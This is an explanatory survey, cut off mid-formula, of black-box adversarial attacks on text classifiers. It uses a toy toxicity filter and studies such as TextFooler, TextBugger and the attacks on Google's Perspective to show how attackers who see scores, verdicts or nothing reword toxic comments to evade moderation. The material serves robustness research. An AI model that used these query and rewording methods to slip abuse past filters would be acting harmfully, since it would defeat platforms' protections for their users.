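# Black-box attacks on text classifiers: attackers who see scores, decisions or nothing, and which of them is realistic on social media

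## What an attacker can see of a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. Email services use classifiers to catch spam, and social media platforms use them to find insults, threats and other abuse in posts. People who want to get a message past a classifier sometimes reword or respell it so that the program misclassifies it but human readers still understand it. Researchers call this an adversarial attack, and the targeted classifier the victim model.

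A white-box attack uses the victim model's parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training, or its gradients, which show how slight changes to its input would change its output. A black-box attack uses neither. Some black-box attackers receive a numerical score for every text they submit, others learn only whether the classifier flagged it, and some learn nothing at all. Researchers disagree about which of these attackers best resembles a person posting on social media. Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, favour the attacker who learns nothing, while Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*, favour those who see some output.

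### From a text to a score to a verdict

A toxicity filter is a classifier that picks out abusive comments. It first turns the comment into a number. The filter built for the experiments in *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) represents each word as a list of numbers (an embedding), averages these lists over the whole comment, and uses a small neural network to convert the average into an output for each of six labels, including "toxic", "threat" and "insult". Many later filters use much larger networks, but their output has the same form. For a single label, s(x) is the score of a text x. It lies between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that the filter rates the text as more toxic.

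The filter turns a score into a verdict by comparing it with a threshold t, which whoever runs the filter chooses. If s(x) ≥ t, the verdict is "flagged"; otherwise it is "not flagged". The choice of t is a policy decision, because a lower threshold catches more abuse but also more harmless jokes. Two platforms that use the same scoring program with different thresholds can reach opposite verdicts on the same comment.

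An invented filter makes the arithmetic visible. Take a message of eight words, A to H, and let its score be

s(x) = 0.10 + 0.30a + 0.15b + 0.10c + 0.15d

Here a equals 1 if the word A appears unaltered in the message and 0 if the attacker has altered it, and b, c and d do the same for B, C and D. The words E, F, G and H add nothing to the score. The threshold is 0.45. The original message scores 0.80, so the filter flags it. Altering A, the word with the largest weight, lowers the score to 0.50, which is still above the threshold. Altering both A and C lowers it to 0.40, and the message passes.

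In a real filter that uses a neural network, a word's weight depends on the words around it, so the same word can count heavily in one sentence and hardly at all in the next. A synonym or a misspelling may also keep part of the original word's weight. The toy filter makes the attack easier, because one alteration removes everything a word contributed.

### What counts as a successful attack

*OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2020), which describes a free software toolkit of that name, defines the attacker's aim as producing an adversarial example. The attacker starts with a text x that the victim model correctly labels y, and makes small changes to obtain a new text x̂. If the true label of x̂ is still y but the victim model assigns it a different label, x̂ is an adversarial example. *From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020) says that the changes preserve the label and should fool machines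 but not humans. The condition about humans matters because an attacker could otherwise replace all eight words of the toy message with a cake recipe, which the filter would be right to let through.

Zeng and colleagues sort the changes by the size of the unit that the attacker alters. In a character-level change, the attacker swaps, inserts, deletes, repeats or replaces characters within a word. A word-level change usually replaces a word with a synonym. In a sentence-level change, the attacker paraphrases the message, adds a distracting sentence, or uses a program to generate a new text close to the original.

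A query is one text submitted to the victim model whose result the attacker can observe. A post does not count as a query if the attacker never learns the classifier's result. The query budget is the maximum number of queries an attacker may make for one text. Zeng and colleagues set it at 500 when they compared the 15 attacks in their toolkit.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of texts the victim model classified correctly before alteration but gets wrong afterwards. Zeng and colleagues drew 1,000 correctly classified sentences from a collection of film reviews for their comparison, so a rate of 90% means that about 900 of them ended up with the wrong label. The rate excludes sentences that the model misclassified without any attack, a little under 10% of the test sentences. It also does not measure whether people still read the text as before. Zang and colleagues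 call this validity and asked human judges to assess it separately.

### Four kinds of access

These two papers appeared in September 2020, share five authors, and sort attacks into the same four classes: gradient-based, score-based, decision-based and blind. The classes are easiest to understand by what one query returns. The right-hand column below applies them to the toy filter after the attacker has changed only the word A.

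| Class | What one query returns | In the toy filter, with A altered |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | The gradient of s at x, on top of full knowledge of the victim model | The weights 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.15 and four zeros |
| Score-based | s(x) | 0.50 |
| Decision-based | The verdict: is s(x) at least t? | Flagged |
| Blind | Nothing | Nothing |

An attacker can't apply the gradient directly to text, because words can't change by small amounts. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* that attackers can compute gradients only on the embeddings and must adapt the method to get back to actual words. This difficulty doesn't arise in the toy filter, because its gradient is the list of weights, which shows the attacker which words to alter.

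Many papers call score-based attacks soft-label and decision-based attacks hard-label. Altering A alone gives a score of 0.50 and altering B alone gives 0.65, so an attacker who sees scores knows that A matters more. An attacker who sees only decisions can't learn this, because no single alteration brings the score below 0.45, and the message is flagged whichever of its eight words is altered.

Researchers have studied some kinds of access more than others. Of the 15 attacks in the toolkit, seven use scores, three use gradients and one can use either. Only two use just the classifier's decisions, and only two use no output at all, so any general statement about attackers with little access rests on four methods.

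### Why more access cannot hurt, and why some attacks do worse with it

Suppose that several attackers face the same filter with the same message, the same query budget and the same permitted changes, and differ only in access. Whatever plan the decision-based attacker follows, the score-based attacker can follow too: on receiving s(x), compare it with t, note the verdict and throw the number away. A blind attacker's plan is open to everyone, since anyone can ignore an answer. And an attacker who holds the whole model can calculate any score at home. Write S* for the highest success rate that any plan could reach with a given kind of access. Then

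S*(blind) ≤ S*(decision) ≤ S*(score) ≤ S*(gradient)

because at each step to the right the attacker chooses from all the earlier plans plus some new ones. Equality is possible. If misspelling every word always worked and left the message readable, the blind attacker would already succeed every time and the others would gain nothing from their better view.

A score reveals the verdict only if the attacker knows the threshold or sees the verdict beside the score. This condition is met automatically when a classifier picks the highest-scoring of several categories, but it may not be met with a toxicity filter. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a commercial service that returned the probability that an image was unsafe for work. Someone who bought access to such a service to attack a website that relied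 on it would know the score but not the website's threshold. In the toy case, this attacker could bring the message to 0.50 without knowing whether that was enough to get it past the filter.

The inequality also concerns the best possible plan, and the algorithms researchers have written can do much worse. Zeng and colleagues ran their comparison against BERT, a language model from 2018. TextFooler, a score-based attack that substitutes words, succeeded on 90% of the sentences. The four attacks with gradient access had the most information but succeeded on only 16% to 47%. SCPN, which paraphrases whole sentences and which they class as blind, reached 68%, more than any gradient-based or decision-based attack in the test.

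Much of this comes from differences in how much each attack could change a text. The attacks were so different that the researchers capped the number of queries but set no common limit on changes to the text. SCPN changed the texts a great deal. Its paraphrases scored 0.56 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, against 0.87 for TextFooler's results. A method that may rewrite everything has an advantage over one that may exchange a few words, regardless of what the attacker can see. The 68% is therefore not evidence that an attacker loses little by seeing nothing of the classifier.

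Image classifiers provide a cleaner case. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on these classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) adapted a strong score-based attack to a setting where the attacker sees only the winning label and its score. They allowed it 100,000 queries per image, and for most of that range it did worse than SignFlip, an existing attack that uses the label alone. The extra score should have helped, but they explain that researchers had hardly worked on this setting and did not yet know how to exploit it. In the much better studied setting where attackers see the scores for all categories, they do better than with labels alone. At 10,000 queries, attacks with full scores almost always succeeded, while the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time.

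### How the scheme came from images to text

Researchers classified attacks by the information they use before the two text papers did. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) divided attacks into gradient-based, score-based, transfer-based and decision-based. They objected that score-based attacks were often called "oracle" attacks, a term that doesn't specify what information the oracle returns. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, makes adversarial examples against it, and relies on transfer, the tendency of such examples to work on other models as well.

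Attacks that used only the classifier's decisions date back to at least 2004, but according to Brendel and colleagues the early ones were specific to linear and similarly simple classifiers. Their own Boundary Attack worked on deep neural networks. It starts from an image so distorted that the model already misclassifies it and moves step by step towards the original, keeping a step only if the model still misclassifies the image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, it ended with slightly smaller distortions than the three gradient-based attacks they compared it with, so here too the attack with less information did better. On other image sets, at least one of the gradient-based attacks did better.

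A few months later Ilyas and colleagues made finer distinctions. They used "black-box" to mean that the attacker could submit any image and see the probabilities of all the categories, and then they tested tighter limits. When the attacker saw all the probabilities but had to limit the number of queries, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and needed a median of 11,550 queries. When the attacker saw only the top category and its probability, success fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624. With the top label alone, success was 90% and the median was 2.7 million. These query counts should not be applied to text, because the attacks had to push an image into one particular wrong category out of many. Attacking a toxicity filter is far easier, since there is only one other verdict a flagged message can receive. As the theory predicts, the attack needed more queries and became a little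 less reliable with each loss of feedback.

When researchers adapted the scheme from images to text, they added a class for blind attacks and stopped giving transfer-based attacks their own class. Blind attacks had been rare in the image literature. Suya and colleagues knew of only one successful method that used no queries, ready-made model or other outside information. Papers differ on where transfer-based attacks belong. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* treats them as separate from decision-based attacks, while *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) treats them as a type of decision-based attack.

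### One attack under two labels

The labels for individual text attacks are less settled than the scheme suggests. The two papers of September 2020 disagree on how to label three of them. The clearest example is VIPER, the visual attack of Eger and colleagues, which randomly replaces characters with similar-looking ones. The other two are DeepWordBug, which misspells the words that matter most to the victim model's output, and HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose which characters or words to exchange.

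| Attack | Label in Zeng and colleagues | Label in Zang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER | Blind | Score-based |
| DeepWordBug | Score-based | Blind |
| HotFlip | Gradient-based | Gradient-based in one sentence, blind in another |

A deep difference of opinion is an unlikely explanation, since five people signed both papers in the same month. An early guide to the toolkit, *OpenAttack* by thunlp (the name under which the Tsinghua University group publishes its code), gives VIPER both labels on one page, score-based in the list of attacks and blind in the table below it. Liu and colleagues, whose scheme has no blind class, later also listed visually similar character substitution among the score-based attacks, citing the VIPER paper. Keller and colleagues, one of whom helped create VIPER, call it blind.

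By these definitions, Eger and colleagues are right to call VIPER a black-box attack, because it requires no knowledge of the attacked system and chooses characters at random, without using the system's output. They also considered a version that would alter only the most informative words, but noted that this would be harder to carry out as a black-box attack because those words differ from task to task.

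These labels describe how someone runs an attack, though, so the same program can fall into different classes. If an attacker has VIPER produce twenty versions of a message, submits them all and keeps the one with the lowest score, the whole procedure is score-based. It is decision-based if the attacker instead keeps the first version that passes.

In the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, even the blind attacks query the model, an average of 3 times per text for VIPER and 11 for SCPN. An experimenter needs a query or two to check whether an attack has worked, but 11 looks more like trying several paraphrases in turn and recording a success if any of them fooled the model. If so, SCPN's 68% success rate applies to an attacker who can tell when a paraphrase has worked. A truly blind attacker, who must send a single version without knowing whether it will work, would do worse.

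### What the access class leaves out

Two attackers who get the same type of feedback can still be in very different positions, so a full threat model (a statement of what an attacker wants, knows, sees and can do) has to cover more than feedback. Suya and colleagues use four dimensions: whether the attacker can query the victim model before sending the final text or image, how detailed the feedback is, how closely the attacker's own data resemble the victim model's training data, and how much of such data the attacker has. They also ask whether a ready-made model for a similar task is available to practise on.

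These categories most obviously omit the number of queries an attacker can make. A "score-based" attacker may be allowed ten queries or a million, and one limited to ten can't carry out most of the image attacks above. Zang and colleagues found that attacks on text also had quite low success rates when they allowed very few queries.

A substitute model can matter as much. Suya and colleagues compared score-based attacks that all had access to an image classifier's full scores. An attack that used only the scores needed 2,317 queries on average. When they first made adversarial examples on four substitute models, and spent queries only on the images for which these failed, the average dropped to 117. Both versions succeeded every time. The decision-based attack in *Learning to Attack* also relies on a second model. It is trained on another classifier, whose scores are visible, before it is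 used on the victim model, and the term "decision-based" doesn't cover that training.

Knowing the training data also helps an attacker, who can use it to build a substitute that errs on the same inputs as the victim model. Suya and colleagues think that in practice an attacker can usually collect plenty of roughly similar data from the internet but cannot get the private data used to train the victim model. They found no attack designed for this situation.

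Finally, the four classes don't account for delayed or incorrect answers. Brendel and colleagues point out that adding randomness to the model can seriously disrupt attacks that estimate gradients from scores. In the toy filter, changing B gives a score of 0.65 and changing C gives 0.70. With a random error of up to 0.05 in either direction, a reading of 0.67 could come from either change, so the attacker has to repeat the queries and average the scores.

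Verdicts can be unreliable. If a message disappears from a website a day after it was posted, the filter may have flagged it late, a moderator may have read it, or another user may have complained. The poster cannot be sure that the classifier was responsible, and may have sent several more versions in the meantime.

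## Score-based attacks: following the numbers

Most score-based attacks begin by finding out which words matter to the classifier. The attacker submits the original text, then one copy for each word with that word deleted, and ranks the words by how far the score fell. Working down the ranking, the attacker replaces each word with a synonym or a misspelling, rejects replacements that change the text too much, and stops as soon as the classifier's decision changes.

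On the toy filter, which flags any score of 0.45 or more, the routine goes as follows.

| Query | Text submitted | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original message | 0.80 | Flagged |
| 2 | Without A | 0.50 | Flagged |
| 3 | Without B | 0.65 | Flagged |
| 4 | Without C | 0.70 | Flagged |
| 5 | Without D | 0.65 | Flagged |
| 6 to 9 | Without E, F, G or H | 0.80 each | Flagged |
| 10 | A altered | 0.50 | Flagged |
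| 11 | A and B altered | 0.35 | Not flagged |

The attack takes 11 queries, and the filter flags 10 of them. The attacker uses eight queries to rank the words, with A first, B and D tied for second, C next and the other four words last. Query 10 reveals only what query 2 had already shown, but against a real filter the attacker would have to test each replacement.

### How TextFooler ranks and replaces words

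Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, turned this routine into TextFooler, the attack with the 90% success rate in the toolkit comparison. Write F_Y(X) for the victim model's score for label Y on text X, and X∖w for the same text without the word w. If the model gives the original text the label Y, the importance of w is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w), if the label stays Y

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)], if the label changes to Z

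The first line is the fall in the score for Y. The second line adds the rise in the score for the new label. When there are only two labels and their scores sum to 1, the two brackets are equal, so a word whose removal flips the verdict gets twice the fall in Y's score. No single removal flips the toy filter's verdict, so only the first line applies. I(A) is 0.30, I(B) and I(D) are 0.15, I(C) is 0.10, and the rest are 0.

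TextFooler skips very common words such as "the" and works through the others in order of importance. For each one it collects up to 50 near-synonyms and discards those that are a different part of speech. A separate program then rejects any altered sentence whose similarity in meaning to the original falls below a set limit. TextFooler submits the remaining versions to the victim model. If any flip the label, it keeps the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the true label's score most and moves on to the next word.

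Trying so many replacements takes many more queries than the toy example did. Against BERT, TextFooler used an average of 166 queries for film-review sentences of about 20 words, 1,134 for full reviews of about 215 words, and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words. On the film-review sentences, it cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, so it succeeded on about 87% of the sentences that BERT had classified correctly.

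Most of that success depended on the ranking. When Jin and colleagues picked which words to change at random, but changed the same share of words and chose replacements as before, BERT's accuracy under attack was 68.3% on the short reviews instead of 11.5%. On short news items it was 80.8% instead of 12.5%. The random version still used scores to choose between replacements, so it was not a blind attack.

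### Greedy search, genetic search and swarms

TextFooler searches greedily, choosing the best change to one word before moving to the next and never going back. This works well when each word contributes separately to the score. But suppose a filter adds 0.30 if a text contains B, D or both. In a text with both words, deleting only one would not change the score, because the other would still trigger the addition. The ranking would therefore put both at the bottom, although altering them together would lower the score as much as altering A.

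An attacker could avoid this mistake by trying every combination, but there are far too many. If each of eight words can be left alone or replaced with one of five others, the message has 6⁸ versions, or about 1.7 million. Some attacks instead keep a population of altered texts and improve them together. A genetic algorithm combines parts of the best versions, makes random changes to the results, and repeats.

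*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) uses particle-swarm optimization, a method inspired by flocking birds. The program starts with 60 copies of the text and replaces one random word in each. In every round, it scores all the copies and records the best version each copy has reached, along with the best version found by any copy (the shared best). Each copy may then take words from its own best version and from the shared best. Early rounds favour a copy's own best, which spreads the search out, and later rounds favour the shared best. Random replacements also introduce new words, but they become rarer as more of a copy's words differ from the original, and stop once half do.

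The swarm attack fooled one older neural network on every long film review in its test, but it needed many queries. Scoring 60 copies in each of up to 20 rounds can take about 1,200 on its own. In *Learning to Attack*, Zang and colleagues put the average at more than 2,000 per text, which they considered impractical in a real attack.

Whether a wider search is worth the extra queries depends on the victim model. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) compared several searches in ToxicTrap, a family of attacks that make toxic comments look harmless to a classifier. Their victims included two BERT-type classifiers, one for Wikipedia discussion comments and one for tweets. Besides greedy and genetic search, they tried beam search, which keeps several promising versions at each step instead of one.

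| Search | Wikipedia comments: success, average queries | Tweets: success, average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 99.3%, 48 | 72.2%, 48 |
| Beam | 99.7%, 659 | 90.1%, 442 |
| Genetic | 92.7%, 846 | 80.5%, 1,026 |

On the Wikipedia comments, greedy search almost always worked, and the other two methods used over ten times as many queries for little or no gain. On the tweets, beam search raised success by 18 percentage points but used about nine times as many queries.

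The same experiments show that these rates depend heavily on the victim's training. Bespalov and colleagues retrained the tweet classifier on altered comments with their correct labels, a defence called adversarial training. When the altered comments came from the same greedy attack, that attack's success rate fell from 72% to 11%. When they came from five other attacks, it fell to 6%, so the defence also worked against an attack that was not used in training. The second version became somewhat worse at classifying ordinary tweets. A platform's filter trained this way would be much harder to attack than the unprotected models in most of these papers.

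### An attacker that learns from the scores

Zang and colleagues attributed the high query counts to the fixed rules that greedy, genetic and swarm searches follow. Their own attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring higher rewards.

For a given text, the program stores the probability of altering each word and, for every word, the probability of choosing each possible replacement. At the start all words are equally likely, and so are all the replacements for a word. In each round the program draws some words and replacements at random according to these probabilities. It makes the substitutions one after another and submits the text after each. If the verdict flips, the attack ends. If it never flips, the program calculates a reward for each substitution:

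r_t = P(y|x) − P(y|x_t)

Here x is the original text, x_t is the text after t substitutions, and P(y|x) is the victim model's score for the true label y. The reward is how far the true label's score has fallen since the start. The program then raises the probabilities of the choices that led to large rewards. A choice also receives credit for later rewards, multiplied by 0.4 for each step of delay.

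In their experiments the attacker could alter at most a quarter of the words, which means two in the toy message. Suppose the program draws E and then A. Altering E leaves the score at 0.80, so the reward is 0. Altering A as well lowers the score to 0.50, so the reward is 0.30. The choice of A gets a credit of 0.30 and the choice of E gets 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12. E gets some credit even though altering it didn't lower the score, but A gets more, so the program becomes more likely to pick A in the next round.

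Of the 28 possible pairs of words, only three get the message past the filter: A with B, A with C and A with D. An attacker who drew pairs at random and learned nothing would need about nine rounds on average, or 19 queries. The greedy attack's 11 queries are hard to beat on such a short message, with one possible alteration per word. Learning should help more when each word has dozens of possible replacements, because the program doesn't have to test them all.

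Zang and colleagues compared their learned attacker with three earlier attacks. In each comparison, both attacks used the same list of replacement words. The targets were three large language models from 2019, each trained for a different task, and a commercial Microsoft service that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Each cell below gives the earlier attack's average number of queries, then the learned attacker's.

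| Earlier attack | ALBERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | Microsoft service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 366 → 84 | 640 → 78 | 228 → 48 | 28 → 18 |
| Greedy | 101 → 93 | 173 → 153 | 86 → 47 | 100 → 58 |
| Swarm | 178 → 81 | 212 → 93 | 72 → 39 | 65 → 54 |

The learned attacker also succeeded more often than the earlier attacks against every victim model, and human judges found its texts about as valid as theirs. Its advantage was largest over the genetic attack. It used about 9% fewer queries than the greedy attack on ALBERT and 11% fewer on XLNet, but more than 40% fewer on the other two models.

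The swarm attack's figures here are far below 2,000 because the experiment used texts of 10 to 100 words and stopped every attack at 1,000 queries, or 300 for the Microsoft service.

The program also learns less than its description suggests, because in the score-based version the probabilities belong to a single text and the attacker starts over with the next one. Zang and colleagues tried starting from a program already trained on other texts, but the improvement was too small to justify the extra computing time.

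### Perspective and other commercial services

The best-known public target for these attacks was Perspective, a toxicity filter that Google and its technology group Jigsaw launched in 2017. Its developers collected millions of comments from publishers, asked panels of ten people to rate them, and trained a model on the ratings. Websites could send a comment to Google's servers and receive a toxicity score immediately.

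Perspective returned only that score and left the website to decide what to do with the comment. The New York Times, for example, planned to use it to pick out abusive comments for human moderators. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* that publishers could also show commenters their score as they typed. On a site that did so, anyone writing a comment had the same information about the filter as a score-based attacker.

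Hosseini and his co-workers attacked Perspective through its demonstration page, where anyone could type a phrase and see the score. On 24 February 2017 they took nine abusive sample phrases from the site and made small changes to the spelling or punctuation of the offensive words. The original phrases scored between 79% and 91%, and the altered ones between 2% and 20%. A change that worked on a word in one phrase usually worked on the same word in others, so an attacker could build a reusable list of them. The model also gave high scores to phrases that weren't abusive. When the researchers added "not" to the phrases, most of the insults became denials, but the scores only fell to between 65% and 84%.

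Hosseini and colleagues demonstrated this by hand on nine phrases and reported no success rate or count of failed attempts. They also found that the model was fairly robust to random misspellings of toxic words, so the attacker had to search for changes that worked. One defence they proposed was to block users temporarily after several flagged attempts, which would make that search harder.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, carried out a larger test with an automatic attack. Their program, TextBugger, first picks out the sentences that contribute most to the classifier's verdict. It then ranks the words in those sentences by deletion and tries four kinds of misspelling and one kind of word replacement on each, keeping whichever lowers the score most. The success rates on toxic comments were:

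| Victim | Success rate | Share of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 60.1% | 5.6% |
| IBM's classifier | 61.8% | 7.0% |
| Facebook's fastText | 58.2% | 5.7% |
| ParallelDots | 82.1% | 4.0% |
| Aylien | 68.4% | 32.0% |

Li and colleagues trained the IBM and Facebook classifiers themselves, so only the other three were ready-made toxicity filters. Commercial services that judge whether a review is positive or negative did worse against TextBugger, which succeeded every time against Amazon's and Microsoft's on long film reviews. A spelling checker in front of Perspective reduced the attack's success rate from 60.1% to 35.6%.

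Perspective returned only a toxicity score, so they had to decide which comments counted as toxic. They treated a toxicity score of 22% as a score of 78% for "non-toxic", which, with two labels, sets the threshold at 50%. A website with a lower threshold would have flagged some of the comments they counted as successes.

They also altered 10% of the words at random, which fooled their own toxicity classifiers on at most 1.4% of comments. But someone disguising an insult is unlikely to choose words at random. The words TextBugger ranked highest were mostly openly abusive, and a person could pick them out without seeing any score.

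These results are now historical. The companies told Li and colleagues that they would fix the weaknesses, and Google has since retrained Perspective's model. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help customers move to another tool. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and fewer people now need a separate tool for this task.

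### How many successes still mean the same

A score-based attacker looks for the word replacement that lowers a toxicity score most. That replacement may make the text less toxic, but an automatic count still records a success. This is more likely when replacements come from lists of similar words, because programs that learn word meanings from context often place opposites close together. Li and colleagues found "better" among the nearest neighbours of "worst". *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which an attack on an insulting sentence replaced "incompetent" with "capable".

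Limits on similarity remove some of these cases and make the attacks less successful. When Jin and colleagues switched off TextFooler's limit, BERT's accuracy under attack on the short film reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, and the attack needed fewer queries. The altered texts also moved further from the original meaning. With the limit on, human judges gave 92% of a sample of 100 altered reviews the same label as the originals.

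Li and colleagues asked paid volunteers to label 500 altered and 500 unaltered texts. The volunteers gave the expected label to 94.9% of the altered texts and 95.5% of the unaltered ones. Most of TextBugger's changes to toxic comments were misspellings, which readers can usually correct. A wrong synonym is harder to correct because nothing shows which word it replaced.

Zhu and colleagues ran the largest check on toxic comments, testing 25 versions of earlier attacks, including TextFooler and ToxicTrap, against three toxicity classifiers. They then filtered the results automatically and had people judge 200 texts from each stage.

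| Stage | Texts left | Judged toxic | Judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw results | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Poor grammar removed | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Unnatural texts removed | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Non-toxic texts removed | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

Only 28% of the raw results survived, but more than two thirds of the texts removed were duplicates. The last stage also removed many good examples. It kept a text only if two programs both judged it toxic, and one of those programs was right just 76% of the time. Based on human judgments before and after this stage, about three quarters of the 137,000 texts it removed were still toxic. This estimate is rough because the samples were of 200 texts, but the filter was clearly much stricter than the human judges.

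The 88.5% of raw results that people judged toxic is therefore the better guide to validity. If the same share held for an attack with a reported success rate of 90%, about 80% of the original comments would get past the filter and still be toxic. The true loss may be smaller, since people might not have judged every original comment toxic either.

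## Decision-based attacks: working from verdicts alone

Score-based attackers rank words by deleting them one at a time, but this can fail completely when the attacker sees only verdicts. In the toy filter, which flags any score of 0.45 or more, all eight single-word changes return "flagged", so after eight queries the attacker doesn't know that A counts for more than H.

Real classifiers pose the same problem. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues note in *LimeAttack* (2024) that deleting one word hardly ever changes the label. The problem also affects programs that learn from feedback. Zang and colleagues' learned attacker did well with scores but poorly with verdicts, and Yu, Wang and colleagues suspect in *TextHacker* (2022) that the verdict changed too rarely for it to learn which words mattered.

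### Flip the verdict, then restore the words

Most decision-based attacks on text therefore work backwards. The attacker alters many words at once until the classifier stops flagging the text, then restores the original words one at a time, undoing a restoration only if it brings the flag back. The Boundary Attack on images also starts from a heavily altered input that fools the classifier and moves back towards the original.

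On the toy filter, an attacker who restores the words in alphabetical order gets these results. The attacker never sees the scores.

| Query | Text submitted | Hidden score | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight words altered | 0.10 | Not flagged | Start restoring |
| 2 | A restored | 0.40 | Not flagged | Keep A |
| 3 | B restored as well | 0.55 | Flagged | Alter B again |
| 4 | C restored instead | 0.50 | Flagged | Alter C again |
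| 5 | D restored instead | 0.55 | Flagged | Alter D again |
| 6 to 9 | E, F, G and H restored in turn | 0.40 each | Not flagged | Keep all four |

After nine queries the message passes with B, C and D altered. Two alterations would have been enough, but restoring A first used up most of the room below the threshold. If the attacker restores B, C or D before A, only A and one of the others are still altered at the end. In a random order, A comes first among these four words one time in four.

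The greedy score-based attack needed 11 queries for the same message, and the filter flagged 10 of them. With the decision-based attack, the filter flags only two or three, because each flag corresponds to a word that has to stay altered. That difference would matter on a platform that penalises flagged posts.

### Why real attacks cost more

The toy attack needs few queries because each word has only one alteration, which removes everything the word contributed. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, gave their program up to 50 synonyms for each word. A synonym picked at random may keep much of the original's weight, so the first step can fail. Their program also replaces at most 30% of the words in that step, which is two words in the toy message. A random pair would get past the filter only about one time in nine.

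The attacker also wants replacements that preserve the meaning and read naturally, which random ones often don't. If two words remain altered and each has 50 synonyms, there are 2,500 pairs to choose from. The attacker can rate every pair for similarity and fluency without querying the victim model, but must query it to learn whether a pair still fools it.

In *HQA-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the random start alone changed 39% of the words in short film reviews when used against an older neural network, and the results scored only 18% for similarity in meaning. The full attack changed 11% of the words and scored 75%. The restoring step mattered most in long film reviews, where the full attack changed 3% of the words and a version without that step changed 17%.

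The later steps keep only texts that still fool the model, so the random start determines whether these attacks succeed. In a comparison of four attacks, with 1,000 queries and no limit on the number of changed words, BERT's accuracy fell to between 0.1% and 2.8% on five datasets. The figures were the same for all four attacks because they used the same start. A high success rate is therefore little evidence of a good search, so papers in this field often compare how little each attack changes a text.

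### Making better use of the queries

After restoring words, Maheshwary and colleagues run a genetic search in which every text in the population already fools the model. The search favours the texts closest in meaning to the original, whereas score-based versions favour those with lower scores for the true label. To improve an altered word, the program first tries putting the original word back. If that makes the verdict correct again, the program tries the synonyms and keeps the closest one that still fools the model. A single improvement can take about 50 queries, and the search runs for up to 100 rounds.

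Maheshwary and colleagues believed they were the first to explore this setting for text, but Saxena (2020) had made the same claim four months earlier in *TextDecepter*. According to Yu and colleagues, TextDecepter looks for the most important sentence and then for the critical word in it.

Muchao Ye and colleagues designed TextHoaxer (2022) to avoid the need for a large population. It treats each replacement as a move through the embedding space, where words with similar meanings tend to lie close together, and records the moves in a table of numbers. It uses random trials to estimate how to adjust the table so that the text keeps its meaning, the moves stay short and few words change. LeapAttack, which Ye also led, moves a text towards the point where the verdict flips, estimates a gradient there from random trials, and looks for real words in that direction. These estimates can be wrong,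 and Liu and colleagues argue that both attacks waste queries as a result. LeapAttack did not consistently beat TextHoaxer in later tests.

These attacks used verdicts mainly to check whether a text still worked. TextHacker also uses them to learn which words matter. Yu and colleagues reasoned that verdicts rarely change near the original text but often change when the attacker replaces words in a text that barely passes. Their program keeps a running weight for every possible word at every position. After each replacement it updates the weights as follows, with r set to 0.5:

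- If the text still fools the model, the new word gains r and the old one loses 2r, so the position's total falls by r.
- If the verdict flips back, the new word loses r and the old one gains 2r, so the position's total rises by r.

Suppose A, B and E are altered in the toy message, which then scores 0.35. Restoring E does not change the verdict, so E's total falls by 0.5. Restoring A brings back the flag, so A's total rises by 0.5. The program then becomes more likely to try changes to E and leave A alone. On long film reviews, these weights reduced the share of changed words from 6.2% to 3.4%, while the success rate rose only from 79.6% to 81.5%.

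HQA-Attack improves the restoring step. Earlier attacks calculated once per round how much similarity each restoration would add, then restored words in that order. But each restoration changes the text and can make that order wrong, so HQA-Attack recalculates it every time. It also tries five random synonyms of a word instead of all 50, takes the best one that still fools the classifier, and uses similarity measurements around that word to decide where to look next.

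With 1,000 queries against BERT, HQA-Attack changed 11% of the words in news articles and had a similarity score of 74%. TextHoaxer changed 16% of the words and scored 63%. Liu and colleagues also tested three versions of BERT with defensive training, which still classified 13% to 22% of the news articles correctly after the attack, compared with 3% for the unprotected model.

### How LBA decides what to submit

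In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) object that all these searches are greedy. A greedy search doesn't reconsider a position once it has settled it, which can rule out better combinations. In the toy example, an attacker who restores A first gets stuck with three altered words. LBA (Low-query Budget hard-label Attack) can return to any position that was altered when its search began, even if it has since restored the original word there.

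Its search adapts Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a method for drawing examples from a distribution too complicated to calculate directly. LBA starts from a random successful text and restores some words. In each round it picks one of the altered positions at random, inserts a random synonym, and decides whether the resulting candidate is worth a query. It rates a candidate x′ with a target function:

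π(x′) = I(x′) · Q(x′)

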